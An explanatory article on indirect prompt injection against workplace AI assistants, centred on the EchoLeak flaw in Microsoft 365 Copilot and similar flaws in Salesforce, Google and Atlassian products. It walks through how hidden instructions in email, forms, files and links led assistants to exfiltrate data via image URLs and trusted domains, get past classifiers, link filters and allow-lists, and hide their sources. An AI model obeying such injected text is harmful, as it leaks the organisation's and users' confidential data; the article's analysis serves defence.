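# Can AI assistants be made to leak the data of the organisations they serve?

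## How an assistant with access to company data can be made to leak it

A workplace AI assistant answers questions and carries out tasks for an employee. To do this, it has access to the employee's mail, files, chats and calendar. It is built on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A prominent example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams.

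Such an assistant also reads text written by people outside the company, such as incoming mail, shared documents and web pages. An outsider can place instructions in that text, and the assistant may follow them as though an employee had given them. If the instructions are to find confidential data and send it out, the company can lose that data without anyone stealing a password or breaking into an account. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, meant that an attacker could do this with one email. People disagree about whether such leaks can be prevented. Some security researchers think the weakness is inherent in language models, some vendors rely on layers of imperfect safeguards to keep the risk tolerable, and others want ordinary software outside the model to enforce the rules.

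### From a question to an answer

When an employee types a question into Copilot, software first searches the emails, chats and documents that the employee has permission to open and adds what it finds to the question. Microsoft describes this step in its architecture guide for administrators and calls it grounding; the general term is retrieval. The model receives the enlarged text and writes a response. More software then processes the response before it appears on the screen. According to another page of Microsoft's documentation, this can include further searches, security and compliance checks, and the generation of commands. Microsoft's support pages list emails, files, chats, meetings, the public web and anything the employee attaches as material Copilot can use.

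Assistants use retrieval because a model's training data doesn't include a company's internal documents. In their case study of the EchoLeak flaw, Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out that the same mechanism makes retrieval both useful and vulnerable. Retrieved text helps because it changes what the model predicts, and text written by an attacker changes it too.

A model's context is everything it receives at once. In a workplace assistant, the context holds the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and whatever retrieval fetched. A person would give far more weight to the developer and the employee, who have the right to direct the assistant, than to the sender of an email that happened to match a search, who has no such right. But the software joins all the parts into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and developers have trained modern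 models to act on instructions they find in that sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token.

A model only produces text, so a leak also requires other software to act on that text. This can happen during rendering, when the app converts the model's answer into a formatted page. If the answer contains the address of an image, the employee's browser may request the image without a click, and whoever owns the server can read the whole address, which can hold a good deal of text. It can also happen through a tool call, in which the model writes the name of a function and its inputs, and the surrounding software runs the function, which might send a message or create a calendar entry.

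An exit channel is any route by which data in the assistant's context can reach an outsider, and exfiltration is moving the data out. Microsoft (2025) lists four exit channels: image addresses, links (which leak data only if the employee clicks), tool calls, and covert channels. In a covert channel, the outsider learns a single bit by observing whether the assistant used a tool.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

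The weakness came to public notice in September 2022, when Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, would abandon a translation if the text to translate contained an order to do something else. Warning the model in the prompt that the text might contain such tricks didn't help. Simon Willison (2022) named the trick "prompt injection" a day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

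Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites. If a site pastes a visitor's input into a database command, the database can run part of that input as a command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture.

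He wasn't the first to find the problem. Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), and made the report public on 22 September. Its patent application called the problem "Command Injection", according to Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class*. These are the company's own accounts, but *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, also says that Jon Cefalu told OpenAI about the problem in May and Goodside made it public in September.

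Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, examined how easily simple handwritten inputs could divert GPT-3 from its task. They distinguished goal hijacking, in which the attacker makes the model print a chosen sentence, from prompt leaking, in which the attacker makes it print the developer's instructions. Across 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, success rates reached 58.6% for hijacking with a hateful sentence, 70% for hijacking with a harmless one, and 23.6% for leaking. The newest model tested was the easiest to hijack, at 58.6% against 13.8% for the least vulnerable. Those models are now obsolete, so the percentages don't show how vulnerable current products are.

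These cases are all direct prompt injection, because the attacker is the person typing. An employee who does this to his own company's assistant mostly obtains things he could have looked up anyway. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described a greater threat, which they called indirect prompt injection, where someone other than the user supplies the text. Once an assistant retrieves web pages or mail, an attacker can plant instructions where a search will find them, or email them, without using the assistant.

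Greshake and colleagues tested the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions in the code of a web page that the user had open. Bing Chat followed them, including some that its filters would normally have stopped had the user typed them. They also built mock applications, including a mail program in which the model read an email containing malicious instructions, looked into the user's address book and forwarded the instructions to the contacts. The mock tools returned prepared content and did not access any real system, so the experiments show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

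David C gives a more everyday case. A recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV, and the applicant has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The attack works the same way, with the model treating data as an instruction, though no secret leaks. Microsoft notes that a plain text file is enough for such an attack. White type on a white background hides the passage from human readers.

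### The three conditions for a leak

An injection doesn't always lead to a leak. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

An invented example shows how they work together. Ines buys parts for a furniture maker, and her files include a confidential list of the prices the company pays each of its hinge suppliers. One of those suppliers wants to know what its rivals charge, so it sends her an ordinary-looking email about delivery dates. Further down, the email contains invisible text asking her assistant to look up the hinge prices and put them in the address of an image on the supplier's server.

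A week later Ines asks the assistant where things stand with the hinge suppliers. Retrieval fetches the mail and the price list because both are about hinges. The model writes a decent summary and adds the image address with the prices inside it. Ines's browser requests the image, which puts the prices in the supplier's server log. At most, Ines notices a small broken picture under the summary. The attack is zero-click because she never had to open the mail or follow a link.

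If the company had kept the price list in a store that the assistant cannot search, the model would still follow the hidden passage in the mail and the browser would make its request, but the address would contain no prices. It might still contain Ines's question or a line from another mail, so "private data" has to cover everything in the model's context that the company would not want leaked.

This leak also fails if the assistant never retrieves mail from outside. The price list is still in the context and the browser would still load any image, but nobody has told the model to put the list in an image's address.

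The company can instead block the routes by which data could leave, so that the app loads no images from unknown servers, shows no outside links and has no tool that reaches beyond the company. The model may still follow the supplier's hidden instructions and write the prices into a web address, but the supplier won't receive them. Only Ines will see the address, and she already had permission to see the prices. Blocking these routes keeps the data secret but doesn't protect the quality of the answer. The supplier could still use the hidden passage to make the summary more flattering to itself, since Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat give wrong summaries.

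All three conditions are necessary for a leak, but they are not quite sufficient, because the model also has to follow the instruction. Willison says that these systems don't do the same thing every time. His test identifies where a leak is possible but doesn't measure how often one would happen.

The three conditions for a leak are private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, and each is hard to remove. Companies buy the assistant because it can access private data. A mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content, since anybody can write to it. Willison calls the ways a tool might pass data out "almost limitless", because any tool that can make a web request can do so. Vendors have nevertheless mostly worked on blocking these routes. By June 2025, Willison had seen such attacks reported in a dozen or more products, and he writes that the vendors promptly fixed almost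 all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took.

The conditions don't have to hold at the same moment, because an assistant with long-term memory can store instructions from an email and follow them days later. Greshake and colleagues gave one of their mock assistants such a memory, and it stored the injected instructions there. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes on the last conversation, and then it followed the instructions again.

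### The confused deputy

Companies' existing controls over who may read which file don't prevent the leak, because every check in the hinge story works correctly. According to Microsoft, Copilot's access never goes beyond the permissions of the signed-in user. Ines may read the price list and the assistant works with her permissions, so the file opens. The supplier has no account that anyone could refuse. Microsoft's security team says these attacks rely on the application having the same access as the user.

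An assistant tricked into leaking data is an example of what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, so the output overwrote the billing records.

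Hardy argues that the compiler has authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and "has no way to keep them apart". His remedy was to tie each permission to the purpose it was granted for, so that the compiler would write debugging output only where the user could.

Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to the assistant than to the compiler, because the software would have to identify whether Ines or the supplier asked for each action. The mail has an identifiable sender while it is a separate object, but that information is lost once its text enters the model's context. Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that models cannot take the source of their tokens into account when they process them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason.

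The confusion also doesn't depend on a defect in the ordinary sense. The supplier exploits things that Ines wants from her assistant.

A user wants the assistant to follow plain-language requests, without special syntax to prove that they came from her. Research on "role confusion" that Willison describes suggests that models tell speakers apart partly by style. When the researchers reworded attack texts to look less like the format the model expects, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have found the same meaning in both versions.

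She also wants the assistant to combine sources, because a summary without the price list would be poor. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as an attack that used the assistant's normal work of integrating and summarising data to leak that data.

Users also want an assistant to finish a task without detailed directions, which means an attacker doesn't have to supply them either. In one test by Greshake and colleagues, the injected text told the model to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't say how. The model chatted about the user's plans and job, learned that he was a journalist, and asked whether he wrote under his own name. It then offered him a link to an exclusive online community, with his name included in the address. An attack is also hard to notice when the assistant still completes the original task. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions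 as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* reports a scenario from Microsoft in which a finance assistant reads a doctored description of an outside tool and attaches unpaid-invoice data to its next call, while the user may see a job completed as usual. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users against broad orders, such as reviewing all mail and doing whatever is needed, because wider latitude makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model.

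### Neighbouring problems

People often confuse indirect prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its maker's rules for his own benefit, say to get instructions for making a drug. Jailbreaking puts no third party's data at risk. Willison (2024) insisted that the two are different, and worried that developers who take prompt injection to mean jailbreaking tend to dismiss it, since they don't see a model that embarrasses its vendor as their problem. However, Pillar Security, a vendor in this field, notes that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of security threats, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection. A buyer of "prompt injection protection" therefore has to ask which kind of attack the product covers.

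An assistant can also expose confidential data without an attack if files are shared too widely. For example, an employee asks about salaries, and the assistant finds a spreadsheet that somebody opened to the whole company years ago. No outsider wrote any instructions, and the assistant stayed within the existing permissions. The company can fix this by correcting those permissions. Correct permissions would not have protected Ines's price list, but they do limit the damage, because a poisoned email can extract less through an employee who has access to less data.

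Finally, a model might send data out, or otherwise work against the company that runs it, because of a tendency it acquired in training, with no attacker's text in its context. In a server log, this could look just like the hinge case. One way to tell them apart is to repeat the request without the supplier's mail. If the mail caused the leak, the leak should disappear. Filtering incoming mail would do nothing against a model that misbehaves unprompted, but blocking the routes by which data can leave would hinder both kinds of leak.

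## EchoLeak: how one email could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak worked much like the leak in the hinge example, but in a real product for which Microsoft had already built several safeguards against such attacks. Aim Labs, the research team at the startup Aim Security, found the flaw and described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Later accounts, including Reddy and Gujral's case study, rely heavily on that report. Reddy and Gujral worked only from public material and ran no experiments.

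### From discovery to disclosure

Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). They found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which attempted a fix in April and then discovered related problems in May. Microsoft finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that this was a very long time for such a fix. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took a while to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

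Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could fix the flaw without asking customers to install anything. Aim withheld its findings until the fix was complete, then published them on 11 June 2025. The same day, Microsoft issued an advisory under CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In the advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft wrote that it had fully mitigated the flaw and was publishing the entry for transparency.

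Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US standards agency NIST gave it 7.5, according to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Both organisations assumed that an attacker needs no account and no action from the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality is high. Microsoft's rating is higher because the company also counted effects beyond the component that contained the flaw, and a small risk that an attacker could alter data.

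No real attacker is known to have used EchoLeak. Microsoft marked it as not exploited, Aim wrote that it knew of no affected customers, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 June. None of these statements includes an explanation of how anyone checked. Customers would have had trouble noticing an attack, but Microsoft was well placed to look for one because the stolen data would have passed through one of its services.

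### What the attacker needed

In Aim's scenario, the attacker has no account at the company and cannot query Copilot, but can email an employee from any address. The email contains only text, so a virus scanner has no malware to find, but the message still has to get past the spam filter.

The employee had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question, but she did not have to open the email. In Ravia's account, the email did nothing until a question caused Copilot to retrieve it, so an employee who never used Copilot was not exposed. Goldman's article describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, which could suggest that the attack started when the email arrived.

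The attacker therefore had to write an email that would match questions he couldn't see. Many search systems represent each passage of text as a point in a mathematical space, with similar meanings close together, and fetch the passages nearest to the question. An email about a single subject would rarely come up, so Aim wrote a long one that touched on many routine office subjects, so that a wide range of questions would each match some part of it. The researchers had to guess how Copilot's search worked, but Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no figure for how often this happened or how often the whole attack succeeded.

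There was also a limit on what the attacker could take. Ravia claims that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, meaning the conversation so far, the files and messages that Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the company. Some retellings go further, such as Reddy and Gujral's, which says that the email could coerce Copilot into accessing internal files. In the attack that Ravia describes, the email instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive item already in its context. The employee's own questions largely determined what that item was, so an attack triggered by a question about the canteen menu would probably have yielded little.

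### Four safeguards and how each failed

Microsoft's first safeguard was a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections and stop them before they reach the model. This relies on injections looking different from normal correspondence, but Aim's email read as though the sender were giving instructions to the employee, and it never mentioned Copilot or AI. People email each other instructions all day, so a classifier strict enough to catch this message would presumably have stopped a lot of genuine mail too. Ravia calls detecting such an injection inherently difficult, though not completely unattainable, and adds that developers lack good collections of real injections to train classifiers on.

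Once the email was in Copilot's context, the attacker needed a way to get data out. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the app converts into headings, links and pictures. To prevent leaks through web addresses, Microsoft had built a filter that removed links to outside sites from an answer before the employee saw it. But Markdown has more than one notation for a link, and the filter recognised only the common one. A link in a less common notation passed through the filter and still worked when the app displayed the answer.

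At this point, Aim's attack needed one click. The filter also missed images written in the same alternative notations. An image would have removed the need for a click, but the browser blocked it.

The third safeguard was the Content-Security-Policy, a list that a website gives the browser of the domains from which it may load material. The attacker's server was not on Microsoft's list, so the browser would not load anything from it directly. But the list included broad groups of Microsoft's own domains, on the assumption that a request to Microsoft stays with Microsoft. Aim searched the services on those domains for one that would fetch an outside address on request. It found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but the employee first had to accept an invitation from the attacker. A Teams service did not require this. The browser contacted Teams, as the list allowed,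 and Teams passed the request on to the attacker's server with the data inside it.

The browser enforced this list exactly as Microsoft had written it, so the third failure differs from the first. A classifier will sometimes misjudge a message, whereas the list is a deterministic control, a rule that ordinary software enforces whatever the model writes. Such a control fails when the people who wrote it have overlooked something, and it then fails every time until they correct it.

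The fourth safeguard kept outsiders from using Copilot and limited each employee to their own permissions. It assumed that outsiders could not influence what an employee's assistant did with her files, but retrieval let them do so, as in the hinge example. Gruss told Goldman that the basic design flaw is that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

It is unclear whether a company could have restored the separation itself. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim mentions on its question-and-answer page that customers could configure Copilot to ignore external emails, which would have kept the attacker's text out of the context. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced options of this kind, so the setting may not have existed before then.

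Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which would have pointed to a strange email and might have helped an employee afterwards. Aim also defeated this feature, by including an instruction in the email telling Copilot not to mention it. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen nothing odder than a broken image.

### What "LLM scope violation" adds

Ravia classifies EchoLeak as an indirect prompt injection but argues that defenders need a more specific term. He proposes "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model) for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He argues that an email from outside the company should not be able to refer to data from inside it.

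He supports this with the example of the buffer overflow, an older software flaw in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there. Once programmers had singled out one variety, the stack overflow, they could design a specific defence, which places a known value in memory and stops the program if that value changes. Ravia hopes that naming this variety of prompt injection will likewise lead to a specific defence. Aim had a commercial interest in the idea because it was offering a guardrail against scope violations.

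In a short commentary on Ravia's report, Willison (2025) replied that the pattern was not new and didn't particularly need its own term. He thinks it has the same cause as every other prompt injection.

The new term distinguishes indirect prompt injections that direct the assistant to data outside the attacker's own text from those that don't. It would cover a supplier's email that makes the assistant look up rivals' prices, but not one that only makes a summary more flattering to the supplier. This gives defenders something to check for other than suspicious wording, which was the weak point of Microsoft's classifier. The distinction is less useful for data theft, because nearly every injection that steals a company's data has to refer to data outside the attacker's text.

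The definition is also slightly odd about where the violation occurs. Ines asked about her hinge suppliers, so she presumably wanted her assistant to read the price list, but she never agreed to send the prices to a supplier. A rule against using internal data without consent might allow that leak, whereas restricting where the data may go would prevent it.

### Whether EchoLeak was the first

Aim called EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system, and write that such attacks were largely theoretical before it, with no confirmed breaches. But EchoLeak was itself a demonstration by researchers against a live product, with no confirmed breach, and it was not the first such demonstration.

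Willison's count of a dozen affected products is one reason to doubt that EchoLeak was the first attack of its kind. Two years earlier, in 2023, Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* showed that Microsoft's search assistant could leak a conversation through an image that the browser loaded automatically. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, from the same year, is a closer precedent. It describes an attack on Google's assistant in which the attacker's instructions were in a shared document. Google allowed images only from its own domains, so the researcher received the data through a Google service that ran on one of them. EchoLeak also used an automatically loaded image and sent the data through a domain that the vendor trusted.

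Data had been extracted from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email before EchoLeak. According to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, an email could make Copilot search for other messages and hide their contents in a link as invisible characters. The employee then had to click the link. The researcher reported the hidden-character trick in January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report a day later as low severity. He demonstrated the complete attack in February. It had stopped working by July, but Microsoft never told him how it had fixed the problem.

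Ravia acknowledges earlier thefts, but says that in those cases the user had to direct the assistant to the malicious material, or the attacker could take only very restricted data. This fits the Bard case, where the user brought the document into the conversation and the demonstration took the first twenty words of the chat. It fits the 2024 Copilot attack less well, since that attack could reach other emails, but it still differed from EchoLeak in requiring a click. Each component of EchoLeak had a precedent, but the combination was new. A stranger could send one email to an employee of a company that used a major workplace product, and data could leave without her opening the email, pointing Copilot to it or clicking anything.

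### What the fix closed and what it left

Microsoft closed the route that Aim reported. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from outside content. A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that the company was adding further layers of defence, and in July 2025 Microsoft listed deterministic blocking of known exfiltration methods among its measures. Such blocking can reliably stop a repeat of EchoLeak, but it doesn't cover undiscovered routes.

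The fix left outside email and internal files in the same context. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed by design if Copilot had never used email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. But in their table of defences, they rate that measure as insufficient against zero-click theft and stricter limits on image sources as effective. The table is theoretical, so it can't establish which change would have been enough. Gruss thought the lasting solution was to redesign either the models, so that they better distinguish instructions from data, or the applications around them.

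The list of trusted domains also remained a weak point. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* reports that in October 2025 the list was still extensive and varied depending on which program Copilot was running in. It also describes a new way to send data out, which Microsoft closed in March 2026. The security firm Varonis later found another Copilot flaw that got around the list through Bing's image search, a trusted Microsoft service.

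## The same pattern in other assistants

When Aim Labs published EchoLeak, it warned that the problem wasn't limited to Microsoft. In September 2025, Noma Security, an AI security firm, disclosed a similar leak in a Salesforce product. Ravia told The Hacker News (2025) that this was a variant of EchoLeak, that such flaws are endemic to agents that rely on retrieval, and that more would turn up in popular products. More were later found in assistants from Google, Atlassian and Microsoft itself. The routes by which the attackers' text entered and the data left varied, but what the assistants did in between was much the same.

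### A web form, a shared document and a calendar invitation

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Salesforce also offers Web-to-Lead, a form for companies' public websites that adds whatever a visitor types to the customer records as a possible sale. In an attack that Noma named ForcedLeak, the attacker fills in this form and writes instructions in the description field. When an employee later asks Agentforce to deal with the enquiry, Agentforce reads the field, looks up the email addresses of other potential customers and adds them to the web address of an image.

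*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a copy of Noma's report posted on a forum, gives the description field's limit as 42,000 characters. The fields for names, company and email hold 40 to 80, too few for detailed instructions. Noma also asked Agentforce a general-knowledge question unrelated to Salesforce beforehand. Agentforce answered it, which Noma took as a sign that nobody had set firm limits on what the agent would do.

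In Noma's demonstration, the employee asked Agentforce to look at the enquiry, answer the sender's questions and draft a reply. The attacker had phrased the instructions as questions, so the employee had more or less asked the assistant to follow them, although she can't have wanted it to disclose other customers' addresses. Even a model that never followed instructions in retrieved text would have had to work out which questions she wanted answered.

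Salesforce, like Microsoft, let the browser load images only from domains on a list. One of those domains had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Noma writes that the theft would have been impossible without this purchase. Salesforce took the domain back and began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce's output. Its alert to customers described the new control as protection against data leaks "after a successful prompt injection", so the company evidently expects some injections to succeed.

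In August 2025, between Noma's report and the public disclosure, Salesforce also began requiring a person's approval for a number of standard Agentforce actions. The actions listed in Salesforce's *Security Advisories* include resetting a password, cancelling an order and updating a customer's contact details. The advisories give prompt injection as the reason but don't mention ForcedLeak. The approvals would probably not have stopped it, because the data left when a browser loaded a picture, which is not one of the listed actions.

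Before it found ForcedLeak, Noma had reported a similar flaw to Google in Gemini Enterprise, a platform that can search a company's mail, calendars and documents. Noma called the flaw GeminiJack and published it in December 2025. The attacker shares a document with someone at the company, or sends an email or calendar invitation, with text about an ordinary subject such as budgets. When an employee asks Gemini Enterprise about budgets, it retrieves the attacker's text along with the genuine documents. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* quotes Noma as saying that the attacker could share the document without triggering a notification, and that a search by any employee could then set off the attack.

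GeminiJack gave the attacker more choice than EchoLeak, which took only what was already in the context. The attacker instructed the assistant to run a new search. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* gives the example of a search for emails from the sales department. An employee's question about budgets could therefore lead to the theft of salary files or legal correspondence. The results reached the attacker in the URL of an image, and the employee still got an answer to her question.

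Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma had described the flaw accurately. SC Media reports that Noma told Google about it in June 2025 and that the two companies had resolved it by November. SecurityWeek says Noma told Google in May.

Another attack on Google's Gemini, which the security firm Miggo reported in January 2026, used a calendar invitation instead of an image. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, the attacker sent the victim an invitation with instructions in the event's description. Gemini followed them, summarised the victim's private meetings and wrote the summary into a new calendar event, where the attacker could read it if they could see the event. A list of trusted domains, the control that Microsoft and Salesforce had relied on, does not stop this attack because the data stays inside the calendar service.

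Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* describes an earlier attack that used a malicious invitation with instructions in the event's title. Gemini followed them when the user asked what was on the calendar that day. The researchers used the attack to extract emails and operate smart-home devices. Google said it had fixed the bug.

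Willison, in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, relays a June 2025 demonstration in which data leaked through an equally ordinary channel, a support ticket. The target was Atlassian's MCP server, which lets an assistant work with a company's support tickets. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting assistants to other software. An outsider submits a ticket that contains instructions. When an employee uses the assistant on the ticket, the assistant writes internal data into it, where the outsider can read it. A company could hardly block this channel completely, because a support desk has to reply to the people who submit tickets.

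### Instructions in a link

All these attackers left text where an assistant would later read it. Varonis, which sells data-security products, found a more direct method. Some assistants accept a question as part of a web address, so a link can open the assistant with the question already filled in. If the assistant runs the question immediately, whoever wrote the link can ask it questions as if they were the person who clicked. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection and first reported it in January 2026, in an attack named Reprompt on the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot.

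The method also worked on the business version, where the researchers had expected stronger guardrails. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) describes an attack on the Microsoft 365 Copilot feature that searches a company's mail, meetings and files. An employee clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which a filter for suspicious links is unlikely to block. Copilot treats the search text in the link as instructions, searches the employee's mailbox and puts what it finds into the address of an image.

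Microsoft had a safeguard against this. Once an answer was complete, software marked it as code so that the browser would display any image instruction as text instead of loading the image. But Copilot's answers appear on the screen as the model writes them, so the browser requested the image as soon as its address appeared, before the safeguard took effect. The request went to Bing, a domain on Microsoft's list, and Bing's image search passed it on to the attacker's server.

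Varonis's demonstration took the subject line of a single email. That can be enough to do damage, because services often put one-time login codes there. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft had given EchoLeak 9.3. Some of the difference is probably because the newer flaw requires a click.

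In a link attack, the product passes the attacker's text to the model as the user's request, so even a model that could separate instructions from data perfectly would follow it. The flaw is in the software around the model, and it resembles an older web problem in which a link makes a site act in the visitor's name. A vendor can fix it without changing the model, for example by showing the user the text and waiting for her to send it.

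### Two leaks from Atlassian's Rovo

Rovo is the assistant built into Atlassian's products, mainly Jira, where companies track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. It can also connect to more than 50 other platforms. In August 2026, two security firms published separate ways of making it leak data.

*RovoBlast* (2026) describes another Varonis attack that starts with a link. Clicking it was enough to start the attacker's instructions in the employee's own session, without a warning that the text had come from outside. The attacker didn't need to know which organisation the victim belonged to, because Atlassian's software filled in that part of the address. To get data out, the researchers looked through Rovo's tools and found a research agent that could browse websites in several steps without supervision.

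The researcher loacker reported the flaw to Atlassian and describes the attack in *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*. The instructions got past the model's guardrails by avoiding any open request to send secrets and presenting the task as help with identifying a picture, whereas Varonis writes that most of its attacks needed little or no effort of this kind. Loacker's demonstration extracted a private API key, a credential that lets one program log in to another, from a Confluence page. Atlassian paid a $6,000 reward. It received the report on 4 November 2025 and deployed the fix on 8 July 2026, eight months later.

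PromptArmor, a firm that monitors the AI in its clients' suppliers, hid the instructions in a document. In the firm's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user finds the document online, uploads it and asks Rovo to organise her Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as she asked, then adds the contents to a web address belonging to the attacker and opens it. If she returns to the conversation later, she sees suggestions for her tickets and no trace of the theft.

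The attack worked even when PromptArmor had switched off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation, because Rovo could still open web pages. An administrator who turned web search off to keep data inside the company would therefore have gained much less protection than the setting's name suggests. PromptArmor says the underlying mistake is that no software checks whether Rovo composed a page's address itself. Such a check would distinguish a page the user wanted to read from an address into which the model had just written the user's tickets.

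The Hacker News (2026) compared the two findings and was more cautious about PromptArmor's. The firm calls its attack zero-click, but the user has to upload the attacker's file, which takes at least as much action as clicking a link. PromptArmor says the instructions could equally come from a support ticket or a connected service, in which case the user would handle nothing from the attacker, but its published demonstration used an upload. The Hacker News also treats the result with web search off as PromptArmor's own claim, which nobody else had reproduced.

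PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian thanked it and gave it a case number. PromptArmor sent two reminders, heard nothing more and published on 5 August. The Hacker News could not confirm a fix by 8 August. Atlassian had repaired the link flaw a month earlier, but neither firm's report explains whether that repair also affected instructions in files.

Customers had no patch to install for either flaw, because Rovo runs on Atlassian's servers. Varonis mainly advises them to limit what Rovo can access by disconnecting unused services and keeping legal, personnel and financial files out of its reach. Switching Rovo off is harder. Atlassian turns it on by default in the paid plans, and according to The Hacker News, blocking it for one Jira product leaves its search and chat available as long as another Jira product on the same site still has it.

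### What varies and what stays the same

The table sets the six main cases side by side.

| Case | Made public | Where the instructions entered | Data in reach | Exit channel | What the user had to do | Fix | Known use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce Agentforce) | September 2025 | Public web form | Customer records | Image on an expired trusted domain | Ask the agent to handle the enquiry; no click | Salesforce recovered the domain and restricted output to trusted addresses | None reported |
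| GeminiJack (Google Gemini Enterprise) | December 2025 | Shared document, email or invitation | Mail, calendars and documents | Image address | Search on a related subject; no click | Google resolved it by November 2025 without publishing details | None reported |
| Calendar attack (Google Gemini) | January 2026 | Calendar invitation | Private meetings | New calendar event | No click | — | None reported |
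| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | June 2026 | Link | Mail, calendar and company files | Image request through Bing | One click | Microsoft patched it | None reported |
| RovoBlast (Atlassian Rovo) | August 2026 | Link | Jira, Confluence and connected services | Request to the attacker's site by Rovo's own tools | One click | Atlassian stopped links from running instructions, July 2026 | None reported |
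| File attack (Atlassian Rovo) | August 2026 | Uploaded file | Jira, Confluence and connected services | Tool for opening web addresses | Upload the file and make a request | Unconfirmed on 8 August 2026 | None reported |

The last column is weaker evidence than it might seem. The Hacker News notes that the two Rovo reports contain no evidence of real attacks, but that doesn't prove there were none. Public records can also overstate harm. The "millions" in the title of TechRepublic's *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI* are all the users who might have been at risk. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classes the flaw as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm. But the monitor's explanation for another news article about the same flaw says it directly caused harm. Anyone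 who counts such entries to estimate how often assistants leak data could count GeminiJack as a real theft.

In every row, the assistant was working with an employee's permissions when the model received an outsider's text and acted on it. As with EchoLeak, the attackers did not need an account at the company, and the company's permissions limited the size of each leak but did not prevent it.

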